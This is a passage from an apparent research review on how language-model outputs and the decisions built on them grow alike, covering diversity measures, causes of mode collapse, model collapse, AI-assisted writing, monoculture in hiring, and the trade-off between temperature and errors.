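Another method counts shared sequences of words. Each of B's sentences contains three two-word sequences, and any two of B's sentences share two of these, "time is" and "is a". No two of A's sentences share any. BLEU and ROUGE-L, two common measures, are more elaborate versions of this idea.

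Embeddings should detect that A keeps repeating one idea. For example, the similarity might be 0.9 between any two of A's sentences and 0.7 between any two of B's.

The Vendi score converts such similarities into an effective number of distinct items. An evaluator puts the similarities in a square table, with 1 for each answer compared with itself, and divides every entry by the number of answers. The table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise its structure, then add up to 1 and can be treated as shares. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

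Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For four answers with the same similarity s between every pair, one eigenvalue is (1 + 3s)/4 and the other three are (1 − s)/4. For A, the eigenvalues are 0.925, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025, which give a score of 1.4. For B, they are 0.775, 0.075, 0.075 and 0.075, which give a score of 2.2. The score ranges from 1 for four identical answers to 4 for four completely dissimilar ones.

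| Measure | Chatbot A (one idea, different words) | Chatbot B (four ideas, similar words) | More varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Two-word sequences shared by each pair | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | A |
| Average embedding similarity (assumed) | 0.9 | 0.7 | B |
| Vendi score | 1.4 | 2.2 | B |

The same conflict occurs in real models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model, before and after post-training. In story writing, a measure of word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who looked only at vocabulary would have concluded that post-training more than tripled variety. Across 15 tasks, the Vendi score for 16 answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

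Embeddings capture similarity in meaning only imperfectly. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning and in form. The similarity between embeddings of whole responses correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, and comparing the responses sentence by sentence raised this to 0.61. Embedding similarity had almost no relation to the ratings for form, which depended mostly on features such as lists and length.

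### Are models becoming more alike?

How much more similar different companies' models have become depends on the measure. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a test that asked for original uses for everyday objects, the average embedding distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from the Hivemind study, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

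Qiu and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues' result. But the distance measured sentence by sentence rose by 9.6%, and the models also differed more in vocabulary and in how they opened and closed their replies. The models may be choosing the same broad themes but filling in different details.

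There is stronger evidence that answers from the same model have become more alike. They did so on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. But the five families don't include the largest commercial models. In Parikh's test, which did include them, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answers over successive releases, while several recent Claude models moved away.

### Cause 1: shared training data

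Developers train models on overlapping collections of web text, so different models could learn to favour the same answers before any post-training. Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so researchers have tested this idea on open models.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) post-trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors that taught it the format. The added metaphors did not include the five test topics or the images the researchers expected for them. The model still favoured one image for four of the five topics, so it had probably learned these preferences in pre-training.

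They then tried to change which images the model used most. When they added one example with an image the model already tended to use, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison and wrote about a river 48% of the time. Teaching it such an implausible comparison took five to seven copies of the example.

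Parikh found similar preferences in several base models. For each category, Parikh took about six of the most common answers from the 105 chatbots and checked which one a base model assigned the highest probability. This was also the chatbots' most common answer in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

Word frequency doesn't explain these preferences. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but 92% of the chatbots' vegetable answers were "carrot". The favourite answer was the most common word, out of all the answers models gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. Shared data remains the most plausible reason that separately trained base models agree, but nobody has yet identified which features of the data cause this.

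### Cause 2: training on other models' outputs

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Other models often write those examples, and the new model can pick up their habits. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3. One learned from 2.3 million examples written by two models, and after fine-tuning its answers varied 62% less in meaning than the base model's. The other learned from a wider range of sources, and its answers varied 38% less than the base model's after the same stage.

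The second version started from the first, which had already narrowed, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. But this makes the result more encouraging, because the broader examples restored some of the variety that the narrow ones had removed.

A fairly small number of training documents can lead a model to repeat the same names and settings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If another developer trains a model on that fiction, the new model could also write about characters called Elias.

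"Serendipity" may have spread in a similar way. It made up 46% of answers when Parikh asked models to pick any word. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those show a simulated tool that supplies random words, and the tool returns "serendipity" most often. This is only a correlation, since Parikh didn't test whether removing those examples would eliminate the pattern.

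Copying is harder to prove for the leading commercial models. Jiang and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, but they suggest that sharing data suppliers or training on text from other models could explain why models from different countries resemble one another.

### Cause 3: human preference for the familiar

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias and argue that it makes a model's responses less varied when developers train the model on human ratings. They examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find a response more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability.

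Zhang and colleagues describe the reward that a response earns in training as:

reward = true quality + α × ln(base probability)

Here α is the strength of the bias, which they estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model they used. A common form of preference training maximises the reward but also penalises the model for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best solution multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β). When several responses have the same true quality, that leaves:

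new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Because γ is greater than 1, the most typical response gains at the expense of the others. Suppose a base model has three equally good jokes about coffee, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the first joke's probability rises to:

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 66%

If the penalty is one sixth as strong, γ is 7 and the figure is 97%. The effect is the same as lowering the temperature, except that training builds it into the model. It also explains why models could become more alike even if their raters had no contact with each other. If several base models produce the same joke most often, the same human bias will make all of them produce it even more often.

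These values of γ are only illustrations. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the likelihood per token, but the formula uses the probability of a whole response, so their estimates don't give γ for a real chatbot.

### How much does preference training explain?

The table shows the embedding-based variety of answers from Karouzos and colleagues' two versions of Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training, as a percentage of the base model's level. The last column covers reinforcement learning, which in these models rewards answers that a program can check.

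| Model and task | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, examples from two models (15 tasks) | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Olmo 3, examples from more sources (15 tasks) | −38 | −23 | −5 |

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on Tülu 3 70B, another open model, using poems. The variety score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Preference training removed about half of the remaining variety, but supervised fine-tuning accounted for more than two thirds of the total loss. Typicality bias in the preference data therefore can't be the main cause of the loss in this model, unless it also influenced the choice of examples for fine-tuning.

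Other studies differ on which stage reduces variety most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. The answer probably depends on the data as well as the method. Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce variety much. Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average.

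Replacing human raters with judge models may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that these models also favour text they can easily predict.

Some of the lost variety doesn't matter to users, because a base model's answers include many different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues excluded those mistakes by measuring variety among correct answers only. On a programming test, 38% of the decline remained, so most of it came from eliminating errors. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. In story writing, a judge model chose the post-trained versions' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the post-trained stories were much more alike.

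### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no new training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but gives a typical range of jokes when asked for a set with probabilities. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary request. After preference training, Tülu kept about 67% of the base model's variety with this method, compared with 24% without it.

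People also noticed a difference. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

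An independent test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) was less favourable to verbalized sampling. On simple questions, with 50 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for many answers covered 90% of the possible answers, while the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 69%. Much of the gap seems to come from where the instruction appeared, because a plain request in the system prompt covered only 68%.

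Asking for originality also has limited effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas didn't increase significantly. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, so the request mostly replaced one set of common answers with another. Raising the temperature isn't a reliable solution either, because it adds more incoherence than novelty, according to *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026).

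### Whose opinions do models reproduce?

Similar answers are a more serious problem when they express opinions. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with US opinion polls. Models trained on human feedback tended to match the views of liberal and well-educated people, while people over 65 and widowed people were among the groups they represented worst. One OpenAI model expressed approval of President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, although the public was divided. A model's answers can favour one group's views and also leave out the disagreement within that group.

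Those models are now several generations old, but post-training still narrows answers about values. In a set of conversations about contested topics, answers from the Olmo 3 version that learned from two models had 78% less variety in meaning than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues found that its answers often contradicted one another, but they couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected several points of view or mere inconsistency.

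Preference training could produce this kind of narrowing even if nobody intends to promote a view. Karouzos and colleagues cite research showing that training with a single reward can turn a majority preference into near-total dominance. If 60% of raters favour one side of an argument, the model may take that side almost every time. NIST's draft profile listed the promotion of selected opinions at scale as a result of homogenization. That example seems to have been worth keeping, because preference training could have this effect.

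### How model collapse begins

Post-training narrows the range of a single model's answers, an effect researchers often call mode collapse. Model collapse, by contrast, develops over a series of models trained on earlier models' output, and it typically begins with the loss of rare items.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 sentences in a collection of human text contains a certain dialect word.

1. The first model learns this proportion exactly and generates 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.
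2. If none does, a second model that trains only on those sentences never sees the word and can't pass it on.
3. If the word does appear, the second model learns its share of that particular sample. It then generates its own 1,000 sentences, and the word may disappear at this step instead.

The chance that the word has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. A word that appears in 300 of every 1,000 sentences has almost no chance of disappearing within ten rounds. Common material therefore makes up a growing share of what remains, even if no developer or rater prefers it.

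Real models do more than count words, and they introduce further errors. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) names three sources of error: samples are limited, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure is imperfect. These errors accumulate from one generation to the next.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Nature* in 2024 by repeatedly fine-tuning a small language model on text that the previous version had written. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original human text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

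### What happens when developers keep real data?

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of that work in April 2024, arguing that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each round with adding new synthetic data to everything collected so far. In a simple linear model, replacement makes the error caused by noise grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times its original size. With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, and the error grows as:

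1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum is about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old human writing remains available alongside new machine-written text. But *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions, and cites work in which biased data selection sped up collapse. For example, if developers keep only the synthetic texts that raters like best, their preference for familiar text could narrow the data again in every round.

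The amount of real data in training also affects collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. When only 10% of the training data in each round was fresh and real, errors still accumulated and the model's output became more spread out. Collapse can therefore make outputs worse without making them more alike.

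Researchers don't agree on what counts as collapse, which makes some results look more contradictory than they are. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as performing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, even the accumulation example counts as collapse, although accumulation stops the error from growing without limit. Training on ten rounds' worth of real data would cut the original error to about a tenth, whereas training on one round of real data and nine of synthetic data raises it to about 1.55 times its original size.

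Parikh, Fortier and colleagues found that the open models they tested already shared preferences after one round of pre-training, and that fine-tuning made those preferences stronger. Model collapse therefore isn't needed to explain why today's chatbots all say "oak".

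## Does AI make people's work and institutions' decisions more alike?

Chatbots often give similar answers to the same request, but a writer can reject a suggestion and an employer can overrule a score. Researchers have therefore compared finished essays, computer code and hiring decisions as well as models' raw output.

### Essays and stories written with AI

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. With either model, they could press a key to see five possible continuations. Writers accepted suggestions about 70% of the time, and the models supplied about a third of the text.

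The researchers collected 100 essays of each kind. They used a language model to summarise each essay as a list of main points, then measured how much the wording of those points overlapped between essays on the same topic.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between main points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Main points that were distinct | 94% | 93% | 88% |
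| Five-word sequences that were unique | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Overlap was about 8% higher with InstructGPT than without a model, which is a small but statistically significant difference. GPT-3 had no significant effect on overlap, although it contributed just as much text. The text people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the extra overlap came from InstructGPT's contributions. This fits the evidence that post-training makes a model's output less varied.

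In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser compared stories by writers who received AI-generated ideas with stories by writers who did not. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), raters judged the assisted stories more creative individually, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer therefore has a good reason to use the tool, even if the stories become less varied overall.

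*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* also cites larger figures from research comparing human essays with GPT-4's, in which the human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection. That research doesn't show how much variety people lose when they write with a model's help. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a reanalysis of an experiment in which people designed toys with or without ChatGPT. Only 6% of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the other group's, but the review calls this the extreme case among the tasks.

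AI help can also make one group's writing more like another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects tied to their culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles, but saved them less time than they saved Americans.

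### Who supplies the idea?

The effect depends on what people ask the AI to do. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered analysis of an experiment on metaphors. The metaphors, as a group, became less varied when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people supplied them and AI only polished the wording.

An AI that responds with questions can increase the variety of people's ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote ideas and then refined them with a model. When the model responded with questions, their refined ideas differed more from one another than their initial ones had. When it responded with suggestions, their ideas for using everyday objects became more alike, but their ideas for new products stayed varied.

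*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) compared groups of people, groups of AI agents and mixed groups on a guessing task. People made significantly more unique guesses when AI agents were present, and they performed slightly better. The agents were other players, so people could respond to their guesses without handing over any of their own work.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

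The clearest field data come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve the same data problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied 61,565 programs that contestants submitted to 285 competitions between 2019 and mid-2026, comparing those from before ChatGPT's release with those from after.

One small detail changed dramatically. Programs that use randomness often start from a number called a seed, and programmers usually don't care which number it is. Many already chose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 92% in May 2026. Burtch's regression implies that it grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and 1.2 afterwards. (His text gives 0.92 for the later period, but that is the increase in the monthly rate.)

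Burtch then measured two kinds of similarity within each competition. The literal text of the programs became more alike. The average distance between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.02 a year relative to the earlier trend. Variable names and routines for loading data converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. Burtch found no significant change in the overall approach, which he measured with embeddings designed for code. He attributes this to contestants telling an assistant which method to use but leaving the routine details to it. This matches the metaphor experiment, in which variety persisted when people kept control of the ideas.

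The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is weaker than the evidence that wording converged. The margin of error for the change in approach includes a decline in diversity as large as the one in wording. Competitions with more AI-written comments also had slightly more similar approaches, although the link was about half as strong as for wording. Kaggle also rewards competitors for beating their rivals, so they have more reason to be different than someone writing a routine report.

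Studies of ordinary prose can mistake a change in text length for a change in similarity. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examines Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' Reddit comments became more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu cut the same comments to different lengths, the 150-word versions appeared more similar to one another than the 10-word versions. The difference was eight times the effect Liu originally reported.

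They then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real change in content. The random comments still reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. The same test fully reproduced an apparent convergence on technical Stack Exchange sites after ChatGPT's release. With length controlled, conservatives and liberals on Reddit became more alike between 2019 and 2022, but this convergence stopped before ChatGPT existed.

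Liu and Shu did not identify which commenters used AI, so their result doesn't rule out an effect of AI. But it shows that a rise in embedding similarity over several years is poor evidence of homogenization unless researchers control for text length. Their criticism matters less for Padmakumar and He, who also counted repeated phrases and compared essays of similar length. Liu and Shu accept Doshi and Hauser's finding and warn that a common correction to embeddings can wrongly reverse it.

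### Two employers and one ranking tool

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many organisations on the same model or similar ones. The name comes from the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even under ordinary conditions.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates using its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

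Suppose there are three candidates, two equally good and one bad. A firm's own evaluator ranks the bad candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The algorithm never ranks the bad candidate first, but ranks them second 55% of the time and last 45%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the bad candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | Firm uses the algorithm | Firm uses its own evaluator |
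|---|---|---|
| Other firm uses the algorithm | 27.5% | 30% |
| Other firm uses its own evaluator | 11% | 26% |

The algorithm is the safer choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 27.5% chance of a bad hire, compared with 26% if both had kept their own evaluators. The increase comes from whichever firm hires second. Under a shared ranking, it must take the runner-up, who is the bad candidate 55% of the time. Its own evaluator would compare the two remaining candidates afresh and prefer a bad one to a good one only 40% of the time.

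Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm with this effect exists for any level of human accuracy. They don't prove that every shared algorithm is harmful. In the example, both firms would do better with an algorithm that ranked the bad candidate second only 50% of the time than with their evaluators.

The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on it for one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare in these models is the total quality of the people hired, so it leaves out the effects on people whom every firm rejects.

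### Counting the people whom every system rejects

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a measure for those people, called outcome homogenization:

outcome homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

The denominator is the share that would result if the failures were independent. Suppose three employers each reject 20% of applicants. Independent decisions would leave 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of applicants with three rejections. If the employers always agreed, the figure would be 20%, and the measure would be:

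20% / 0.8% = 25

A value of 1 means that the systems fail the same people no more often than chance would predict. Higher values are hard to compare between settings because the maximum depends on the rejection rates. If three employers each reject half of their applicants, the ratio is at most 4 (50% / 12.5%), which it reaches when all three reject the same people. If each rejects 20%, a ratio of 4 means that 3.2% of applicants were rejected by all three. Reports of the ratio should therefore include the share of people rejected everywhere.

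Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether shared training data leads models to fail the same people. They trained models for several prediction tasks on German credit records and US census data, using either the same people's records for every task or a separate sample for each. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often. Tests of each model's accuracy would not have revealed this, because error rates were nearly identical in both cases.

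Sharing a pre-trained model had less consistent effects. In a test with photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared pre-trained model. In the census data, the measure was close to 1 for racial groups but higher for individuals. An audit that compares only racial groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

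### Four million real applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, some of the same researchers analysed about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Its algorithms, which are not language models, recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers rarely considered those applicants further.

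Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none (0.418⁴). Among those who applied for ten, 4% got none, which is also more than the researchers calculated for independent decisions. One reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a person who plays badly once takes the same results to the next employer.

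The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers take this as a sign that the extra rejections at pymetrics come from centralised screening. The comparison is suggestive, but the economists had designed their applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who judged them separately would agree about some of them.

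The researchers also asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But when the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic range of jobs, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### Would different language models disagree?

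Employers might hope to avoid monoculture by buying models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Data | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
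| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably choose the same ones too. But whatever the reason for the agreement, asking a second model for a second opinion won't expose a mistake if both models give the same wrong answer.

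Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with 20 language models and real résumés. Each firm used its model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used various language models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because all the firms would interview the same quarter. Using different models therefore helps a lot, but much less than independent judgements would. Some of the remaining agreement may be justified, since some applicants don't suit the job.

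In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate justified agreement from shared bias. They gave ten open models, each from a different developer, a vacancy and two candidates, and asked which candidate to invite to interview. They then repeated each comparison, changing one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time.

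Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from agreement unrelated to race, gender or age. Post-trained models also gave more weight to skills, degrees and job titles, so some of this agreement probably reflects better judgement. But eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training. Exclusion averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones with the same qualifications. Employers using ten different suppliers would therefore have got much the same age bias from most of them.

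Neither study observed real employers using these models. Bone and colleagues tested models small enough to run on a single chip and used short profiles instead of full résumés. Their results show how such models could exclude people, but not how many applicants have lost interviews this way.

### When is sameness a cost?

Agreement between decision-makers is often desirable, since two applicants with the same record should get the same result. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the usual objection to monoculture in hiring fails. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model of two firms.

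Their main argument is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the number of algorithms. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one person is left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. If the rankings are random, each candidate's chance of being that person is also one third in both cases. A given candidate comes last in 2 of the 6 possible orders under a shared ranking, and gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings when the firms rank separately.

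Kim and colleagues' simulations support part of this defence. In simulations with a fixed number of jobs, where applicants could choose between offers, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when firms shared a single model, because those it ranked highly had several offers. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applicants to 30 firms were about twice as likely to find a job as applicants to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked at random. That could help people with little time or money for applications. But firms fared worst with a shared model, because it was least likely to place the best applicants.

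If the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture needn't increase unemployment, but it may change who is unemployed. If most models rate older applicants lower, the same number of people may be out of work while more of them are over 45. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can also exclude a group, and that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one shared tool. This is a fair point about a tool that regulators can inspect, but it is less reassuring when employers use ten seemingly independent models that share a bias.

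The argument also holds only if the number of places is limited. Suppose several banks use the same fraud detector and it wrongly flags one customer. Nobody else gains the account she is refused, so each additional bank that relies on the detector adds to the harm.

Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by the objection that shared information can stop people from trying unfamiliar options. If the first few recruiters on a platform ignore a good candidate, the platform's algorithm may stop showing that candidate to anyone. Separate systems would give the candidate several chances to make a first impression. The researchers prove that in a simple model, given enough time, groups with separate information are more likely to identify the better of two options. A single system that pooled everyone's information did even better in most of their hiring simulations, but they doubt anyone could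 build one in practice.

In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and Creel (2023) judge a system by the paths to opportunity it leaves open to each person. They argue that no set of algorithms should severely limit access to opportunity, because people need the freedom to pursue different kinds of life. By this standard, a rejected applicant's complaint still stands even if someone else got the job.

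When AI makes writing more alike, some people lose more than others. An AI suggestion may improve an author's story but leave readers with a narrower choice of stories, and Indian writers may lose their style while Americans keep theirs. Repeated use of the random seed 42 harms hardly anyone, because one seed is as good as another for most purposes.

No single employer can see whom the others reject, so Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run standard audits to measure how closely different firms' hiring biases match. The pymetrics study shows that this can be measured when a supplier shares its records, although employers that use several suppliers would need to combine data from all of them.

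## Does reducing one of these risks make another worse?

A museum can lower its chatbot's temperature to get more predictable answers about its history, or raise it to get more varied poems. Experiments show that the link between less confabulation and more homogenization is weaker and less regular than it would be if temperature strongly affected both errors and variety. Some changes to training or sampling improve variety without adding errors.

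### Temperature, errors and variety

A small medical test showed the expected trade-off between accuracy and variety. In *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o four emergency cases, 250 times each at five temperatures, and asked each time for a leading diagnosis and two alternatives. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, the share of correct leading diagnoses fell from 100% to 89.4%, while the average number of different diagnoses per case rose from 4.5 to about 26.

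At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o was right every time in all four cases, so a higher temperature could not improve its accuracy. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy to 70.4% for a bile duct infection but left it at 100% for carbon monoxide poisoning. If the model's most probable diagnosis had been wrong, GPT-4o would have repeated the mistake at a low temperature.

Lowering the temperature had more mixed effects when models answered questions about documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on documents that a program had generated from a database of known facts. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models fabricated less at higher temperatures when asked about things that weren't in the documents.

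This may be because the invented answer is often only slightly more probable than an abstention. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, greedy decoding gives the invented answer every time, while sampling at a temperature of 1 gives it 60% of the time. The choice of model affected accuracy far more than temperature did. Temperature changed the accuracy of six models by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst models was 72 points.

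At very high temperatures, models can fail to give an answer, which is different from confabulating. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, raised the temperature of 13 open models from 0.7 to 1.3. Six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, but their share of wrong answers stayed flat or fell. They lost accuracy because they wrote until they reached the length limit or never stated an answer. A test that counted every response without a correct answer as a confabulation would misclassify these failures.

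Raising the temperature doesn't always add much variety either. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories from versions of the open model OLMo. When the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1, a score for the similarity of each version's stories fell from 99.2 to 76.9 for the supervised fine-tuned version but hardly changed for the others. This fits evidence that post-training can concentrate probability so heavily that temperature has little effect.

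### Why new answers bring new errors

Suppose a museum had two founders, so either name is a correct answer. At a temperature of 1, the chatbot gives the first founder a probability of 90% and the second 9%. Every other name is false, and each has a tenth of the probability of the one before it. Doubling the temperature changes the totals:

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
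| First founder | 90% | 68% |
| Second founder | 9% | 22% |
| All false names together | 1% | 10% |

Raising the temperature makes the second founder appear more than twice as often, but false names appear ten times as often. A higher temperature flattens all the probabilities, so unlikely answers become more common whether or not they are true.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, proved that this problem grows with the length of the answer. They define diversity as the effective number of valid outputs a model produces, divided by the number that exist. Their proof assumes answers of a fixed length and probabilities that fall by a constant factor, as in the example, with every valid token ranked above every invalid one. If the model must produce almost no invalid output, the limit approaches:

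diversity ≤ (1/2)^m

Here m is the number of places in the answer where more than one token is valid. When m is 10, the model effectively covers at most about 0.1% of the valid answers at any temperature.

A model whose answers lack variety may still have other valid answers available. When asked for a random US state, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. A program given the number of valid tokens at each step could choose evenly among only those, which would give full variety without errors. Open-ended requests are harder. In tests of 14 models, valid and invalid tokens were often mixed far down the ranking, where no simple cutoff could separate them.

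### What theory rules out

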